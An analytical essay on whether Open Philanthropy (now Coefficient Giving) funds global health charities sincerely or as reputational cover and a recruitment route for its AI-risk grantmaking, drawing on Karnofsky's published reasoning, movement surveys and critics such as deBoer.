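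The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a different complaint in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. He argues that effective altruism is "functionally a branding exercise" because it advertises an aim nobody could reject, doing good effectively, and then turns out to be about strange topics such as AI catastrophe and the feelings of termites. He applauds the malaria work and wants people to continue it without the philosophy.

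### What Open Philanthropy wrote about its image

Reputation was one of the funder's stated reasons for supporting several causes. In the 2016 essay, which is still on Coefficient Giving's website, Karnofsky wrote that people had sometimes questioned the organisation's motives. He argued that supporting a variety of causes, some with more obvious appeal than others, would make it easier for casual observers such as the press to understand its values. Because media coverage shapes many people's first impressions, he thought this could make a substantial long-term difference to "our brand and credibility".

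Animal causes raised this worry too. Open Philanthropy said in its 2018 update that putting everything into them would greatly reduce its chances of influencing other philanthropists, because the success of its whole approach to giving would then depend on one small and unusual field.

In 2018, Karnofsky defended "straightforward charity", by which he meant giving that clearly comes from a serious, rational wish to help the less fortunate. He felt he would fall short of his own moral standards if he gave almost nothing to outstanding ways of helping poor people and saved the money for speculative projects, such as AI. But he also saw some appeal in "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". He thought that a version of himself who had never studied AI risk would instinctively distrust a funder with no straightforward charity programme, so having one might help Open Philanthropy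 connect with people it wanted to reach.

This reasoning affected how Open Philanthropy planned to spend the money. Half of the 10% set aside for straightforward charity was to be spent as a fixed 5% of each year's giving. Open Philanthropy explained in its update that past generosity could not fully meet some of its goals, which related to signalling and personal virtue, so it had to give a significant amount every year. A funder interested only in saving the most lives would have left the timing open, as Open Philanthropy did with the other half.

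The other board members generally did not share Karnofsky's argument about signalling, but he thought they would accept a broader reason for the allocation. He expected them to agree that without it, they would be more nervous about deceiving themselves, especially since much of their other work had become so ambitious. That reason concerns their own judgement rather than the press. One of them, Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell with Karnofsky and had obvious reasons to support its charities for their own sake.

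Reputation helped to justify the health budget, and at least one leader said so openly. That confirms part of what critics suspect, but a funder can want to be trusted without wanting to hide anything.

### When does a signal become a disguise?

A costly gift can be evidence that a donor cares about the recipients, because it costs more to a donor who doesn't. Suppose a funder is considering giving $100 million to malaria charities. If she cares about the poor, she may think the gift does 80% as much good as her favourite use of the money, so by her own standards it costs her $20 million. A funder who cares nothing for the poor loses the full $100 million. If a reputation for caring is worth $50 million to each of them, only the sincere funder will make the gift.

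If the reputation is worth $150 million, both funders will make the gift, so it no longer shows which one has good motives. A good reputation is probably worth more to a funder that spends over $1 billion a year on AI than to one that spends tens of millions. The same health grant is therefore weaker evidence of good motives today than it was in 2018, even if the motives haven't changed.

Even if global health giving is an uninformative signal, it is a disguise only if it leads people to believe something false. A funder that cared only about AI could buy malaria nets to win trust and say so in its annual report. The purchase would be calculating, but nobody who read the report would be misled. It would become a disguise if the funder kept that reason from the people whose trust it wanted, or talked about nets to distract them from how much it spent on AI.

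Much of the behaviour in dispute falls between these cases. The philosopher Sebo (2024) hypothesises that effective altruism is partly "esoteric", a term for moral views that work best when people don't openly teach or follow them. He reasons that doing the most good requires people to think indirectly, using that ultimate aim to choose more immediate ones. For example, a longtermist might support health charities because they build trust, and over time come to treat health as a goal worth pursuing day to day. Whether she is deceiving anyone depends on what she tells them about her reasons.

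Open Philanthropy passes this test better than some of its allies in the movement. Karnofsky published the signalling argument in the same document that proposed shares for longtermist causes and straightforward charity, with charity possibly getting a fifth as much. He probably wouldn't have published those figures if he had been trying to use global health giving to hide AI spending. But the casual observers whose impressions he hoped to influence were the people least likely to read the document.

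### Would cover require this much money?

If health giving were only for show, the funder should give the smallest amount that looks generous. Karnofsky said his interest in straightforward charity was "threshold-based", meaning any allocation that felt significant would fully achieve its purpose.

Global health giving has far exceeded the fixed 5% a year that the signalling argument was meant to support. In 2018, 5% of the year's giving would have been about $9 million, but GiveWell's charities received about $70 million. The $1 billion set aside in 2026 is also far above that level. The signalling argument therefore doesn't explain most of the health money.

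One explanation is that the people in charge wanted to save lives. GiveWell chose to spend the flexible half of its allocation quickly because it thought the benefits of giving sooner outweighed the likely investment returns, which is consistent with caring about what the money achieves. But GiveWell also said that the total for 2017 was not based on how much its top charities needed.

A sceptic can reply that a larger AI budget needs more cover. Coefficient Giving raised its health allocation to $1 billion in the same year that it expected AI giving to almost triple. It gave other reasons for the increase, but a funder seeking goodwill might also have given such reasons. Still, the increase gives little support to the sceptic's explanation, because a cut could have been explained just as easily, as a sign that the funder no longer needed cover.

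Health giving that the funder did not publicise would be more informative, but Open Philanthropy announced its large health grants and has openly discussed the benefits of a good reputation, so there is no clean test. The history is weak evidence against the idea that health giving is cover. Moskovitz and Tuna were already backing GiveWell by 2011, when it set up the project that became Open Philanthropy, so they were supporting health charities four years before the AI programme began and before they had any large AI budget to protect. Tuna later said that for most of her time as a donor her heart was in global health. This also fits badly with the idea that health was the pretext and AI the real purpose, though she was describing her own motives.

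Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to stop funding some unusual causes is evidence against the claim that health giving works well as cover. It was already giving large sums to health, but still judged that these causes took too much attention and put its reputation at too much risk. If funding malaria nets could make any other grant respectable, Moskovitz would have had less reason to drop invertebrate welfare or refuse to fund research on digital minds.

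### Do malaria nets recruit people for AI?

The evidence for the recruitment claim is much better. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main forum and conferences, has described its outreach as a funnel, which many people enter after hearing about effective giving and a few follow through to devoting their careers to the movement's priorities. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the case for reducing existential risk.

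Some organisers deliberately kept that later step out of public view. In 2011 a leader of the group that ran the giving pledge wrote in an online forum that a new careers organisation should talk about "lives saved" in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk if an excellent opportunity arose. In 2015 Scott Alexander, who supports work on AI risk, wrote that its proponents should be "kind of quiet" about it in public-facing spaces. Gleiberman quotes both statements.

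According to the movement's 2017 member survey, new members typically favoured poverty relief at first and then branched out, with AI becoming more appealing after "time and further exposure". This is the best survey evidence that people move from health to AI, but the same pattern can appear even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 people join for poverty relief and 30 for AI. If 20 from each group are still active five years later, AI's share has risen from 30% to 50% only because more of the poverty group left. Gleiberman thinks many of those who resisted the turn towards AI did drift away after 2018.

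Members' accounts show that at least some people changed their minds. One wrote of being drawn to the movement by GiveWell's charities and taking several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped". Another called near-termist causes an "on-ramp". Jan Kulveit, who now runs a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, agreed with the focus on the far future when he discovered it in 2016, but was uneasy about the gap between what the movement told outsiders and what its core members believed. With some exaggeration, he compared it to "a conspiracy or a church".

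Persuading a malaria donor to care about AI is not dishonest in itself, since people often change their priorities when they hear new arguments. Critics object to persuaders who already want her to prioritise AI but pretend to be undecided. Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, reported hearing this complaint. By 2019 an official guide for organisers acknowledged the problem and recommended a better approach, which was to start with familiar causes but also mention AI, so that newcomers would not feel they had been subjected to a bait and switch.

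Recruitment still doesn't explain the size of the health budget. A recruiter needs a persuasive example of effective giving, and GiveWell's research would provide one whether Coefficient Giving gave the recommended charities $100 million or $1 billion. Open Philanthropy also paid for recruitment that didn't involve health. By Gleiberman's count, it gave more than $5 million to Kulveit's summer programme, which she describes as an entry point to careers in AI safety.

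It is also unclear whether people who move to AI stop helping the poor. In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander writes that critics who tell him they prefer mosquito nets to AI almost never donate to nets themselves. Believers in AI risk, he says, describe comparing the two in a spreadsheet for hours and then giving to both. If they give their own money privately, publicity is an unlikely motive. But these are anecdotes from a supporter, and Gleiberman reports that many members of the movement had stopped giving significant sums by 2022 because they saw their work as their contribution.

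### How open is the AI work?

The AI work was public. The same 2016 essay that mentions "brand and credibility" also names AI risk as one of Open Philanthropy's causes. By 2022 the press was prominently covering effective altruism's shift from global poverty toward the far future. The full headline of MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) said that the far future counted "a lot more than the present". The New Yorker introduced Lewis-Kraus's profile, *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (2022), by saying that William MacAskill's movement had set out to help the global poor and that his followers now worried about runaway AI.

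MacAskill himself was publicising longtermism. His 2022 book on it became a bestseller and took him to The Daily Show, and a review of the book featured on the cover of Time (Crary 2023). A movement that wanted to hide its interest in the far future behind malaria nets would not have mounted that campaign. The campaign is better evidence about the years after 2020 than about the early 2010s, when MacAskill was writing mainly about global poverty for the general public.

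The effective altruism movement has sometimes been less open about its money than about its beliefs. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for events. When Gleiberman asked the Centre that October to confirm the purchase, it asked why she wanted to know. She explained, but it stopped replying, so she obtained the deeds from the land registry. Open Philanthropy did not publish its grant of about $22.8 million for the house and its renovation until February 2023. At $5,500 per life, the same sum spent on malaria nets would save about 4,100 people. The grant was for the movement in general, not specifically for AI, but a donor who knew only the movement's appeals for frugality and bed nets would have had good reason to feel misled.

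Donors to Coefficient Giving now face less of this risk. Since it turned its programmes into separate funds, someone who gives to the lead poisoning fund is not unknowingly paying for AI safety. She may still lend her reputation to an organisation that spends heavily on AI, but she can learn about that spending from its website, even if she can't work out AI's exact share of the money.

### Does AI risk damage the health charities?

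The opposite complaint is that the association with AI risk puts off people who would gladly pay for malaria nets. DeBoer thinks talk of AI catastrophe spoils a sensible case for effective charity, and that the people who want to sideline poverty will steer the movement. Yudkowsky wanted more work on AI but had a similar fear. He wrote in 2015 that making AI part of the movement's public face was "just shooting yourself in the foot".

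Funding both causes can help the reputation of AI safety work and hurt that of global health work, so both complaints can be true at once. Suppose the public would rate a health funder 8 out of 10 for trustworthiness and an AI safety funder 3, and rates an organisation that does both at the average, 5.5. The AI work then gains 2.5 points from the association and the health work loses 2.5. Among people already worried about AI, the AI safety work might instead improve the reputation of a health programme they considered unambitious.

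A worse reputation harms health charities only if it reduces the help they can give. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025. If about $100 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a third of its three-year commitment, other donors gave about $327 million. The connection with AI would have left GiveWell worse off that year only if it had driven away another $100 million from them, nearly a quarter of what they would otherwise have given. In 2026, with $1 billion set aside, the loss would have to be far greater. This compares having both the funder's money and its reputation with having neither. GiveWell would do better still if it could take the money without the association.

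DeBoer proposes something close to that, keeping the malaria prevention and dropping the movement. *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* replies that the movement is part of what makes people give. Alexander says he probably wouldn't donate much if he hadn't pledged to give away 10% of his income, and he compares the community to Alcoholics Anonymous, which helps people do what they already want to do. That is a reason to keep the pledge and the charity research, but neither depends on the same organisation funding both bed nets and AI safety.
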